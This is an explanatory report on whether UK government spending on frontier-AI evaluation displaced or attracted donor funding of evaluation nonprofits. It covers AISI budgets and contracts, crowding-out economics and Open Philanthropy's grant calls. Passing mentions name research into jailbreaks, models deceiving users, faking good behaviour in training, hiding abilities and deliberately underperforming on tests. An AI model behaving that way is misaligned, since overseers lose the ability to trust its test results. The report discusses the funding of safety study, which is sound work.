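# Did government spending on AI evaluation displace or attract philanthropic funding of evaluation nonprofits?

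## What the UK government began paying for, and who paid before

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Before 2023, a few small non-profits that relied on donations pioneered testing these models independently of the companies that built them. In 2023 the UK government began paying for tests too, and the US government followed on a smaller scale.

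Donors can respond to government funding in several ways. They may decide that a service the state now pays for no longer needs their gifts, and economists call the resulting fall in private giving crowding out. They may instead see the government's interest as a reason to give the field more money, which is crowding in. Or they may keep their total giving the same but move the money to work the state does not cover. To a non-profit that loses its grant, this reallocation can look just like crowding out.

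It is hard to tell whether government spending displaced or attracted philanthropic funding because both rose in the same years. Rapid progress in AI probably increased both. A rise in donations after 2023 therefore does not show that government spending attracted them, and it does not rule out displacement, since donors might have given even more without that spending. Nobody can observe what they would have given, and no published study appears to estimate it for AI evaluation.

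### What an evaluation is, and what it costs

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, whether it deceives its user when that would help it finish a task, or whether they can talk it past its refusals (a "jailbreak"). British officials have sometimes used the word more narrowly. In a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a government website for public contracts, they described evaluations as "programs that assess the dangerous capabilities of frontier models" and listed research on jailbreaks separately.

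Building an evaluation takes several steps. *AISI ChemBio* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the award notice for a contract to test models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, a copy on a procurement-tracking site, describes the work. The supplier writes questions or tasks and a rubric for grading the answers. Human experts attempt the same tasks to provide a baseline for the model's score, and experts also do grading. The contract also supports "human uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Cyber tests can be more elaborate. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish.

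Most of the cost is staff. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the institute's forerunner, wrote in its second progress report that recruiting leading researchers to government had been its hardest challenge, because pay in the field had risen sharply and the state could not match it. Testers also need computing power, and the taskforce complained that company researchers had far more of it than those in universities and the public sector.

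The government also paid outside specialists. DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services* (2023) records a £487,325 contract with Faculty, a British AI company, which ran from 5 September to 3 November 2023 according to the matching notice on Contracts Finder (2023). Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, received £88,000 for two weeks of work on cyber evaluations that September (Contracts Finder, 2023), and a notice on Find a Tender, another official site, lists a £406,100 contract with the same firm for the same kind of work. In early 2024 the government paid Gryphon Scientific, a life-sciences consultancy, £392,487 for twelve weeks of analysis and research, according to a Contracts Finder (2024) notice that includes an extension. Twelve weeks of cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice in the same period cost £293,151, according to another Contracts Finder (2024) notice. Where the notices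 give dates, the prices work out at between about £24,000 and £57,000 a week. A few months of specialist help on one family of risks can therefore cost as much as a small charity's annual payroll, though these are fees for consultancy under time pressure, and a non-profit with salaried staff may well work for less.

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) justified paying for outside testing in its first progress report by arguing that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or else AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Developers test their own models and know them best, but they also have a financial stake in releasing them, which gives them a reason to interpret ambiguous results favourably. Ministers added in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that a state needs its own technical expertise to act on a fast-moving technology. Independence was limited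 from the start because outsiders can test only what a company lets them access. The taskforce depended on a promise several large developers made in June 2023 to give it early and deeper access to their models.

### Who paid before 2023

The best-known outside evaluator was ARC Evals, a non-profit team that grew out of the Alignment Research Center and became METR in December 2023. The Frontier AI Taskforce noted that the team had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to spread to new computers and keep running without human help. Donors supported the organisation, but it is less clear who paid for those tests. The companies must at least have provided access to the models, and the taskforce did not mention a fee. The British government was barely involved at this stage. When Ian Hogarth, a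 technology entrepreneur, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher.

### The British money

The most frequently quoted figure is the £100 million that the UK government announced in April 2023 for its Foundation Model Taskforce. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, calls this "initial start-up funding". It was a one-off commitment with no annual figure, and not all of it was for safety. The government planned to invest it in infrastructure for large AI models and in procurement for public services, with the first public-service pilots due within six months. In September, after the body had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, a note by the technology industry's trade association, techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*, still described its work as researching AI safety, finding uses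 for AI in the public sector, and strengthening British capabilities. These announcements do not show how much of the £100 million went to evaluation.

In October 2023 the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. According to AISI's *Third progress report*, the new body soon took on 23 more researchers and began testing advanced models before their release. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on threats such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the institute will not work on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change.

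DSIT (2025) put the institute's budget at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the same £240 million in June 2025, so the two announcements should not be added together. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations" and warned that its figures were a guide and that actual spending might differ. The plan cut the annual budget by about 9% in 2026/27 and then held it flat, so inflation would erode it further. A funder who read the plan in late 2025 had little reason to expect the government to fund much more of the field.

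That changed a year later, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half the whole four-year plan. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported the same sum after the Chancellor's speech. The Treasury did not say which years the money covers. If the institute spent it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, its budget would rise to £100 million a year. The announcement dates from October 2026, so any effect on donors is still to come. The equivalent US agency gets about $10 million a year, according to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*.

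All of these budgets cover a whole institute, including its staff, computers, software and research as well as its contracts and grants, so only part of the money can have reached non-profits. Comparing the £66 million with a foundation's grants to evaluators therefore doesn't show that the state outspent the foundation.

### The taskforce's eleven partners

The taskforce had to show results at the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted in November 2023, and it could not hire a full team in time. So it partnered with organisations that already did the work. It named 11 partners across its two progress reports, and those reports and CFOtech UK describe the partners' work.

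| Partner | Legal form given | Work with the taskforce | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Non-profit | Risks just beyond current models | Not stated |
| RAND | Non-profit | The same line of work | Not stated |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit | Evaluations of social effects | Not stated |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit | Links with the wider scientific community | Not stated |
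| OpenMined | Non-profit | Technical infrastructure for safety research | Not stated |
| Redwood Research | Not given | The same line of work as ARC Evals | Not stated |
| Apollo Research | Not given | Loss of human control over AI | Not stated |
| Trail of Bits | Company | Cybersecurity | Contracts |
| Faculty | Company | Whether models help novices do harm | Contract |
| Gryphon Scientific | Company | Models and the life sciences | Contract |
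| Advai | Company | Weaknesses in AI systems | Contract |

The last column shows evidence of a contract for all four companies, but nothing comparable for the non-profits. The notices already quoted cover three of the companies, and a government release preserved in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023) refers to "new contracts" with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty. Among the non-profits, the taskforce wrote that it was working closely with ARC Evals. It also took the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project on secondment, but did not say who paid their salaries. OpenMined called its arrangement a strategic partnership and gave no sum.

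The government may still have paid the non-profits under agreements that it did not publicise, or covered only their expenses. Whether it paid them matters a good deal for the question of crowding out. If the government paid ARC Evals, some of the evaluator's costs moved from donors to taxpayers, and donors could have given less without the work shrinking. If it did not, donors were subsidising the state's first tests, and a grant to an evaluator gave a donor more influence in 2023 than in 2022. A rational donor would have reason to give less in the first case and more in the second, but the taskforce's own reports do not show which one happened.

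### Four ways a government can change an evaluator's income

A government can affect a non-profit evaluator's income by doing evaluations itself, buying them, giving grants for them, or raising demand for them. UK AISI has done all four at once, which is a large part of why its effect on donors is hard to determine.

Most visibly, the UK's AISI does evaluations in-house. Its director, Beaumont (2025), reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that its technical team had tested more than 30 advanced models. The institute has recruited over 100 technical staff and has what it calls priority access to top models. Crowding out is most plausible here, because a donor could see a well-staffed public body with better access than any charity and conclude that donations are no longer needed, even if the government gives non-profits no money. The state also competes with non-profits for staff. Within its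 first 11 weeks, the taskforce's team included researchers with experience at Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, both of which it listed as partners. However, the institute gives away testing software such as Inspect, which other organisations use and which may save a small evaluator some engineering.

When the government buys evaluation work, the money goes to outside organisations. The early contracts were awarded quickly and without competition. DSIT received one bid for the contract it gave Faculty, and justified the award by saying that, for technical reasons, no other supplier could provide the service. By July 2025 the process was more competitive. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids for a contract worth up to £5 million, with quality counting for 70% of the score and price for 20%. Rethink Priorities UK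 won, though the notice does not record whether it is a charity. The institute also paid a company called Smarter Society £2.3 million in 2024–25 to administer a fund for external evaluations.

DSIT considered buying on a larger scale. In its *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), it sounded out suppliers for a three-year arrangement worth an estimated £19.5 million, covering fields from chemistry and cyber misuse to persuasion and autonomous systems. It stressed that it had no obligation to go ahead. If it had spent the full amount, companies, universities and non-profits would have shared £6.5 million a year, about a tenth of the institute's 2025/26 budget.

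Under such a contract, the government decides what the non-profit tests. The framework would also have required bidders to meet security standards and handle sensitive material, which takes staff time. A non-profit that wins a contract may need less donor money for the contracted work, but as much as before for its own research and perhaps more for administration.

With a grant, the applicant usually proposes the project and keeps more control over it. UK AISI launched or expanded several grant programmes in 2025, and Beaumont wrote that its funding for the wider field had drawn thousands of proposals. Philanthropies also contributed to at least one of these programmes, the Alignment Project. Government spending has not driven away a donor who joins such a fund, though the donor may have taken the money from somewhere else.

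The least direct route is through demand for evaluations. Intelapp's *AI Strategic Business Partner* preserves a notice in which the institute said it wanted to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations. Governments can also create customers without spending much. The Treasury listed technical standards among the purposes of the new £120 million. If developers or their insurers come to expect an independent test against such a standard, evaluators could charge for it. A donor might then reasonably give less, because the evaluator would have income from companies and no longer need the gift.

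## How crowding out works and how it is measured

Economists usually start with a donor who wants something to exist and does not mind who pays for it. If such a donor wants AI models tested, a test the government buys is worth as much to them as one they buy themselves, so government spending frees some of their money for other things. Economists call testing a public good because people benefit from it whether or not they paid. In the early 1980s, Peter Warr and Russell Roberts worked out how donors to a public good should respond when the government starts paying for it, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian generalized the theory in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986).

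### A donor who cares only about the total

Suppose a donor has wealth w and divides it between a gift g to AI evaluation and everything else they value. Everyone else, including the government, spends T on evaluation, so the total is G = g + T. The donor cannot change T.

The donor splits wealth w between a gift g and everything else, so everything else + g = w. Adding T, the amount others have spent, to both sides gives everything else + G = w + T, where G is the total. The donor is therefore in the same position as someone with wealth w + T who picks the total directly but cannot pick less than T, because the donor cannot take that money back. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) write the donor's choice in this form in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the theory.

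The size of the response follows from it. Let a be the share of any extra wealth that the donor would spend on evaluation, and suppose for simplicity that this share is the same at every level of wealth. The donor then wants a total of a(w + T), and gives whatever is missing:

g = a(w + T) − T = aw − (1 − a)T

An extra £1 of outside funding in effect makes the donor £1 richer. The donor wants to spend only a fraction, a, of that pound on evaluation, so they cut their gift by £(1 − a) and total funding rises by only £a.

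For example, take a donor with £100 million who would spend a fifth of any extra wealth on evaluation, so a = 0.2.

| Government spending on evaluation | Donor's gift | Total |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £20m | £20m |
| £10m | £12m | £22m |
| £25m | £0 | £25m |
| £40m | £0 | £40m |

The first £10 million of government money reduces the donor's £20 million gift to evaluation by £8 million, and at £25 million the gift reaches zero. Past that point the donor would prefer a smaller total but has nothing left to withdraw, so each further pound from the government adds a full pound to the total. The measured rate of crowding out therefore depends on how much the government spends. It is 80% at £10 million but only 50% at £40 million, because the donor could withdraw only £20 million.

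So far the government's money has come from somewhere other than the donor. If the government instead taxes this donor to raise the £10 million, the donor has £90 million left, w + T is still £100 million, and they still want a total of £20 million. They therefore give £10 million, and the total is the same as it would have been without the government's spending. Economists call this neutrality, and it is the best-known result in the theory. Faias and colleagues show that it doesn't depend on the donor's tastes, but it does require that everyone who pays the tax is also a donor and that nobody pays more in tax than they had been giving. If the donor pays only a fraction t of the cost, the same algebra shows that they cut their giving by 1 − a + at for each pound the government spends.

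The formula also holds other donors' gifts fixed. Two donors with £100 million each and the same preferences would together give £22.2 million if the government spent nothing and £13.3 million if it spent £10 million. That is a fall of £8.9 million, compared with £8 million for the single donor, because each relies partly on the other to add to the government's spending.

### Does the model fit AI evaluation?

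British taxpayers pay for UK AISI, while much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from American foundations, which pay little or no British tax. So t is close to zero, and full neutrality should not hold.

A foundation that pays none of the tax may still cut its evaluation funding by almost as much as the government spends. For a foundation, "everything else" in the model means its other grants. If it would put only 5p of an extra pound into evaluation (a = 0.05), the formula gives a cut of 95p for every pound the government spends, and the foundation moves that money to other causes. The size of the cut depends mainly on whether good evaluation projects run out. If evaluation could absorb several times its present funding with little loss of quality, a foundation that believes in it would put most of an extra pound there, so a would be close to 1 and government spending would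 displace very little.

A second objection is that donors care about more than the total. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, argued that assuming otherwise leads to untenable conclusions and that economists needed to reexamine why people give. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, gave the standard answer, that people also get satisfaction, or "warm glow", from the act of giving. A government grant can't replace that satisfaction, so a donor who feels it withdraws less than the simple formula implies, and crowding out is incomplete even when the donor pays the whole tax.

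It is unclear how much warm glow foundations feel. Professional grantmakers who compare projects by expected results probably fit the simple model better than someone who gives £20 to a hospice. But they may also want achievements they can call their own, and they may feel responsible for an organisation they helped to start. Either motive would make them slower to withdraw their funding when the government starts to contribute.

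The assumption I would expect to matter most for AI evaluation is that a state test and an independent test are the same good.

The simplest way to relax this assumption is to count each government pound as only s pounds of the work the donor wants. The donor then cuts their gift by (1 − a)s for each pound the government spends. If the donor in the example thinks a pound of state testing is worth 50p of independent testing, they cut their gift by £4 million instead of £8 million when the government spends £10 million. A donor might discount state testing because ministers can redirect it, or because they want someone outside government to check the government's own claims.

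The two kinds of testing could also be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A non-profit's new test is worth more if a government institute can run it on unreleased models and ministers will act on the result, so government spending should then raise donations. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger. Barbieri and Malueg show that, even within the standard framework, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one once donors have private information.

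### Charities that stop asking

In the model only donors make choices, but charities respond to government grants too. Fundraising takes money and effort that most managers would rather put into the charity's work, so a charity that wins a grant may fundraise less. Donations then fall even if donors are as willing to give as before.

Andreoni and Payne (2011) tried to separate the two effects in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* They used tax returns from 1985 to 2002 for 8,062 American charities working in areas such as housing, food, employment and human services. A simple comparison over time showed almost no relationship between government grants and donations. They did not trust this result, because events such as natural disasters increase both at once and can hide crowding out. They therefore used the seniority of a state's members of Congress as an instrument, meaning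 something that affects a charity's donations only by changing its grants.

With that method, an extra $1,000 in government grants reduced donations by about $757. The same grant led charities to cut fundraising spending by about $141, and each fundraising dollar brought in about $5.64. The cut therefore reduced donations by roughly $800, slightly more than the whole fall, so the estimate implies that donors would have given about $40 more if fundraising had not changed. The charity still gained around $385, counting what it saved on fundraising.

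These figures are uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the loss of roughly $180 to $1,340 per $1,000. The instrument is also fairly weak. Its F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts grants, is 7.13, and economists often want at least 10. Greater seniority was associated with smaller grants, the opposite of what one would at first expect, though Andreoni and Payne suggest political reasons for this. The estimate also depends on which charities are included. Leaving out crime and legal charities lowers the crowding out to 55%, and adding environmental charities raises it to 126%.

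Two features of AI evaluation limit how far the result applies. Andreoni and Payne counted grants but not payments for services under government contracts, so their estimate does not cover deals like the UK taskforce's with Faculty and Trail of Bits. And an evaluator that depends on a few foundations raises money through proposals and conversations with grantmakers, which take senior staff time, rather than through mail appeals. The effect could still operate, since an evaluator with enough public money might not apply for its next philanthropic grant. A grantmaker's records would then show a smaller gift, but not that the evaluator had never asked. Andreoni and Payne suggest making a government grant conditional on the charity raising matching donations, which would work only if the charity's own behaviour causes the crowding out.

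### Grants that attract other money

A government grant can also signal a charity's quality to donors. *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations* (2017) cites work by the economist Garth Heutel and others for this idea. A donor who lacks the time or expertise to judge an evaluator can take a grant from a specialist government body as evidence that it is competent. The signal should matter most for young organisations with no track record. A grant can also pay the fixed costs of a new project, such as equipment or a first team, so that smaller gifts achieve more afterwards.

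Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, found some support for this in Britain. They studied 5,071 applications to a National Lottery programme between 2002 and early 2006, about 61% of which succeeded. Grants averaged about £151,000 and were mostly for specific new projects. Andreoni and colleagues compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed after the decision. Since the lottery fund might have picked charities that were about to grow anyway, they repeated the comparison on borderline cases, where some applications had succeeded and others with similar scores had failed. Incomes in the two groups had followed the same trend before the decision.

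The winners' total incomes rose by just over 20% on average. For charities with incomes between £10,000 and £100,000, each £1 of grant added almost exactly £1 to total income over five years, so the grant neither displaced nor attracted other money. For those between £100,000 and £1 million, it added £1.64, which suggests crowding in, but the result is only weakly significant overall and not significant in the borderline cases. The estimate also depended on when it was measured. In one borderline group of these medium-sized charities, £1 of grant had added only 48p after three years, which looks like substantial crowding out, but £1.11 after five.

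The study found no clear effect in either direction for charities with incomes above £1 million, partly because the grants were small compared with their budgets. The evidence is therefore weakest for AI evaluators of that size. The money also came from lottery ticket sales through an arm's-length body, so donors may not have thought of it as government spending. The method would suit AI evaluation well because UK AISI's grant programmes have turned away many applicants, and a researcher with the applicants' scores and later incomes could make the same comparison.

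Foundations may respond differently from the general public. Andreoni and colleagues describe earlier Canadian research by Andreoni and Payne, which found some evidence that a government grant reduces a charity's income from other foundations. The suggested reason is that foundations already know a lot about the charities they support, so they learn little from the government's approval. This seems likely to apply to AI evaluation. Donors had backed ARC Evals before the UK taskforce chose it as a partner, so they can't have learned much about its quality from that choice. They could have learned that a government would use the results, which is a different reason to give more.

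### Why the estimates disagree

The nearest comparison to AI evaluation is probably scientific research. According to Andreoni and colleagues, Payne (2001) found that more federal research funding for American universities increased the private donations they received, and Connolly (1997) found a positive correlation between universities' external and internal research funding. Both results suggest crowding in. Connolly's is only a correlation, though, and strong departments attract both kinds of funding. Universities also have alumni, a much larger and less expert group of donors than the foundations that support AI safety.

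Results vary a great deal across the wider literature. De Wit and Bekkers's *Government support and charitable donations*, a review that pools earlier studies, found that about two-thirds of estimates show lower donations where government support is higher. This share does not measure how large the effects are. The review also found that results depend strongly on research design, so laboratory experiments and studies of real charities need to be considered separately.

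Laboratory experiments give clean evidence about cause because the researcher sets the government's contribution and keeps everything else the same. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni taxed some participants and put the money into a shared fund. According to the theory, they should have cut their own contributions by the same amount. They cut them by less, which fits warm glow. But participants in such experiments can see exactly what the "government" has contributed, and there is no charity that could change its fundraising in response.

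Real donors often do not know what grants a charity has received, which is one reason to expect a weaker response outside the laboratory. Observational studies can miss crowding out if they do not correct for factors that affect both grants and donations, as happened in the simple comparison of American tax returns. Reviewers still disagree about how much crowding out occurs. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that there is little evidence of it, while Andreoni and colleagues put recent North American estimates at 80 cents to a dollar per dollar of government grants. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, in *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, compared four theoretical explanations and found that none explains the variation in results.

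Most of these studies follow money into one charity or cause, so they would miss donors who shift their giving elsewhere. *Government Expenditures and Philanthropic Donations* looks for such shifts across 19 countries. Where governments spent more on health and social protection, donors gave more to the environment, international aid and the arts, a pattern the paper calls "crosswise crowding-in". Nineteen countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and countries with large welfare states differ in many other ways. Still, this pattern is the closest in this literature to how a foundation might respond when a government starts funding AI evaluation.

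These studies don't give a percentage that can be applied to AI evaluation. They do suggest looking at what evaluators asked for as well as what they received, at several years of data, and at a funder's other grants.

### Where state and non-profit work overlap

Donors have most reason to withdraw from work that a government can do equally well. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to identify such work. It describes four ways to develop an evaluation: a government institute builds it alone, the institute builds it jointly with contractors, the institute funds an outside group to build it independently, or an AI company builds it. It then narrows the candidates to those with the necessary expertise, security clearance, money and access to models, and from these to those that would be quick and independent enough.

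The answer differs across their examples. Testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information and deep access to the model, so they assign it to government. A non-profit could hardly have done that work, so the government displaces no donor by doing it. Testing how much a model helps people with biological tasks using unclassified information requires specialist knowledge but no clearance. The same is true of many cyber tests in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. For both, they recommend that public bodies fund several outside groups. Crowding out should appear here first, because a government grant and a foundation grant could pay for the same project at the same non-profit.

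The division broadly matches practice in other industries. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws on nine existing evaluation regimes. Thurnherr and colleagues conclude from it that public bodies tend to be more involved where risks are high and information is sensitive, and that this makes evaluation somewhat less efficient.

Thurnherr and colleagues also give donors reasons to keep giving. They warn that an institute could lose its budget and become a "single point of failure", and that evaluators who depend on fees from AI companies have an incentive to please them. A donor who accepts this is paying partly for an evaluator that can survive a change of government and offend a developer without losing its funding. Public money is a poor substitute for donations in that role. They also suggest that institutes could negotiate access to models on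 behalf of outside evaluators, which would make a donor-funded evaluator more useful. Their paper is a set of recommendations that grew out of a workshop, and its contributors include people at UK AISI and Apollo Research, both of which have a stake in the answer.

### What the theory predicts

Each mechanism should leave a different pattern in the records of funders and evaluators, although each pattern also has at least one innocent explanation.

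| Mechanism | What should follow government spending | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Donors leave the field because the state is paying | Lower total giving to AI safety | Donors lose money or interest |
| Donors reallocate | A similar total, with a lower share for evaluation, especially for unclassified biological and cyber tests | Better opportunities appear elsewhere |
| Evaluators with public money fundraise less | Fewer requests and smaller gifts for those evaluators, with little change for others | Evaluators earn fees from AI companies |
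| Public money acts as a signal, seed funding or a complement | New gifts to the evaluators that governments chose, and more joint funding | Donors and governments react to the same advances in AI |

"Lower" here means lower than it would have been without the government's spending. A funder that doubled its grants to evaluators could still have been crowded out if it would otherwise have tripled them.

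## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving: the largest funder's choices after 2023

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, so an evaluator that lost its support would struggle to replace the money. Most of its funds come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving has supported AI safety work since 2015, long before any government paid for tests of frontier models.

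Coefficient Giving's criteria for choosing causes give it a reason to pull back when a government starts paying. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that it looks for causes that are important, tractable and neglected, where neglected means that others give a cause little attention relative to its importance. Government spending makes a cause less neglected. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says it has historically tried to equalise the good done by the last dollar in each area, much like the donor in the simple model.

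The organisation also responds to government budgets in its other work. The letter lists cuts in government development aid among its reasons for seeing more good opportunities to give now. When turmoil at USAID, the American aid agency, halted a programme that Open Philanthropy had funded, Berger wrote that his staff were trying to keep the programme's work going in some form. In the year after the UK government began spending on AI testing, Open Philanthropy started its largest programme of evaluation grants up to that point, although a funder that fills gaps left by governments in global health might well have stepped back where a government was filling one.

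### The call for agent benchmarks

On 10 November 2023, in the same month that the UK launched its AI Safety Institute, Cotra (2023) announced two grant programmes in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. The larger one was for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that testers can reuse, and it covered only "LLM agents". These agents combine a large language model (LLM) with software that lets it act, for example by browsing the web or running code, so it can pursue a goal over many steps.

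Open Philanthropy's call for benchmarks offered grants of $300,000 to $3 million over six months to two years. It wanted tasks that resembled real professional work, and the hardest had to take a specialist at least a few hours. It also wanted scores to climb gradually as models improved, because sudden jumps from failure to success would give no warning. The call covered models' capabilities and excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests and tests of models' values or fairness.

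Open Philanthropy gave as its reason a disagreement among experts about AI agents. Some expected agents to outperform human professionals at almost everything within five to twenty years, while others thought hype and narrow tests had exaggerated what models could do. Existing benchmarks could not settle the disagreement because most consisted of self-contained questions or simple web tasks. Open Philanthropy hoped harder tests would narrow the disagreement and give policymakers a firmer basis for safety rules.

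Open Philanthropy can't have been responding to the new institute's results, because there weren't any yet. But it must have known about the British taskforce, and it still went ahead. This counts against the simplest version of crowding out, in which a donor stops funding work once the government starts funding it. It doesn't show that government funding attracted the money, since the release of GPT-4 that March would have been reason enough.

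Open Philanthropy closed the call in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants. The smaller programme, for research on the real-world effects of language models, had closed in May after $2 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving.

### The 2025 call on capability evaluation

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a second call for evaluation work, with grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It argued that evaluation was not ready for the role people expected it to play. Several AI companies had made "if-then commitments", promises to take a step such as pausing training if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and these promises depend on measuring that ability accurately.

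Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for more funding. The first was that existing tests were too easy. A version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of the five categories of LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biological research skills. If a model fails an easy test, testers can be fairly confident that it lacks the dangerous ability, but a pass proves little. Open Philanthropy wanted tests hard enough that a pass would be strong evidence of danger, which meant tasks that take leading experts days. It was most interested in testing whether models can do AI research, carry out cyber-attacks, undermine human oversight, and adapt quickly to hostile environments.

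The second reason was that the science was weak. Evaluators could measure what a current model did, but they could not predict what the next one would do or how much the same model would improve with new tools and further training. The third was that outside evaluators already struggled to get enough time with models, and tighter security at AI companies would make this harder. Open Philanthropy therefore also invited work on methods that would let a company prove a test result without giving the tester direct access to the model.

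More public spending would not remove these problems by itself, and it makes some of them more pressing, because a bad test does more damage if ministers act on its results. Open Philanthropy cited the network of government institutes formed at the Seoul summit in 2024 as a sign of growing interest in policies that depend on evaluation. This is the closest its calls come to arguing for crowding in, on the grounds that governments planned to rely on these measurements and someone should pay to improve them. But the network was one of several examples, and the call would have made sense without it.

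### Tests that donors funded and governments ran

Government institutes tested models with two of the benchmarks that Open Philanthropy funded. It supported Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, to create Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges in which a model has to work through several steps to break into a system. It also supported LAB-Bench. According to the 2025 call, the UK and US institutes used both benchmarks, along with tasks from METR, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

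This is the funder's own account, and the funder has an interest in showing that its grants mattered. Open Philanthropy made the same point when it was looking for other donors, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which includes the two benchmarks among the first successes it lists. However, the claim is specific and the call links to the institutes' reports, so anyone can check it.

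Here donor and government money complemented each other. The donor paid to build a test that anyone could use, and the governments supplied staff and access to unreleased models, which gave the donor a reason to pay for more benchmarks.

The gifts may have displaced government spending. Without Cybench, the institutes might have built or bought something similar, and the UK was already buying cyber evaluation work from a private firm.

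The funder also in effect subsidised UK AISI, a government institute, by supporting work on its software and evaluations. The 2025 call encouraged applicants to build their tests in Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software, and treated this as a bonus rather than a requirement. It also invited proposals to extend Inspect, for instance by converting existing tests to run on it or by building realistic "sandboxes", sealed-off computer environments where an agent can act without doing harm. Berger describes how engineers working with Arcadia Impact, a grantee, designed new evaluations for UK AISI and built infrastructure for its library of tests contributed by outsiders.

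The two funders also shared ideas and advisers. Open Philanthropy's call took at least four research questions from a list that UK AISI had published for academics, including whether further training can reveal abilities that a model hides during a test. Open Philanthropy also thanked Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, for comments on a draft. This overlap makes cause and effect harder to separate, because funders who consult the same people tend to fund the same work at the same time, whichever moves first.

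### The $40 million call for technical safety research

While the evaluation call was open, Open Philanthropy ran a larger one, *A Call for AI Safety Research*. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. The call listed 21 research areas in five groups and marked eight as favourites.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | Examples |
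|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | Finding inputs that make a model misbehave; testing systems meant to contain a hostile model |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | Models that fake good behaviour in training; models that hide dangerous abilities |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | Using a model's internal workings to monitor or steer it |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | Estimating the chance of rare but serious failures |
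| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | New ideas for controlling systems far more capable than people |

Open Philanthropy had both calls open at once and referred applicants from one to the other, which suggests it was not leaving capability tests to the state and moving its funding to safeguards. Several of the 21 areas are also evaluations in the broad sense. In the area on hidden abilities, for instance, it sought tests of whether a model could deliberately underperform when examined. So part of the new money went towards a different kind of evaluation.

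The funder itself attributes its choices to progress in AI. According to the CEO's letter, better models had made safety experiments more practical, so the main obstacles were now money and skilled people rather than a lack of useful research ideas. Open Philanthropy admitted in its appeal to other donors that it had been slow to act on this and was catching up.

One passage in the call bears on displacement because it pointed applicants to other sources of money, including three UK AISI programmes: grants for systemic AI safety, a bounty scheme for new evaluations, and a programme for academics. Open Philanthropy and the British government could therefore have paid for the same project. If Open Philanthropy turned down researchers because they could apply to the government instead, that would be direct crowding out. Nothing it has published suggests that it did, and it told applicants to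 have a low bar for applying because it wanted to learn how much demand there was.

### How much of the money went to evaluation

The most specific published estimate of Open Philanthropy's spending on evaluation comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a late 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. It found $28 million of technical safety grants in the funder's records for that year, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluation and benchmarking.

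The post's quick count covered the grants in the public list filed under risks from advanced AI, except those for policy. It sorted them by subject, mostly from their names, and according to the post it contains errors. The list was also incomplete, because about two months of the year remained and some approved grants had not yet appeared on the website. The count left out a separate programme that funded much of Open Philanthropy's training and recruitment of researchers.

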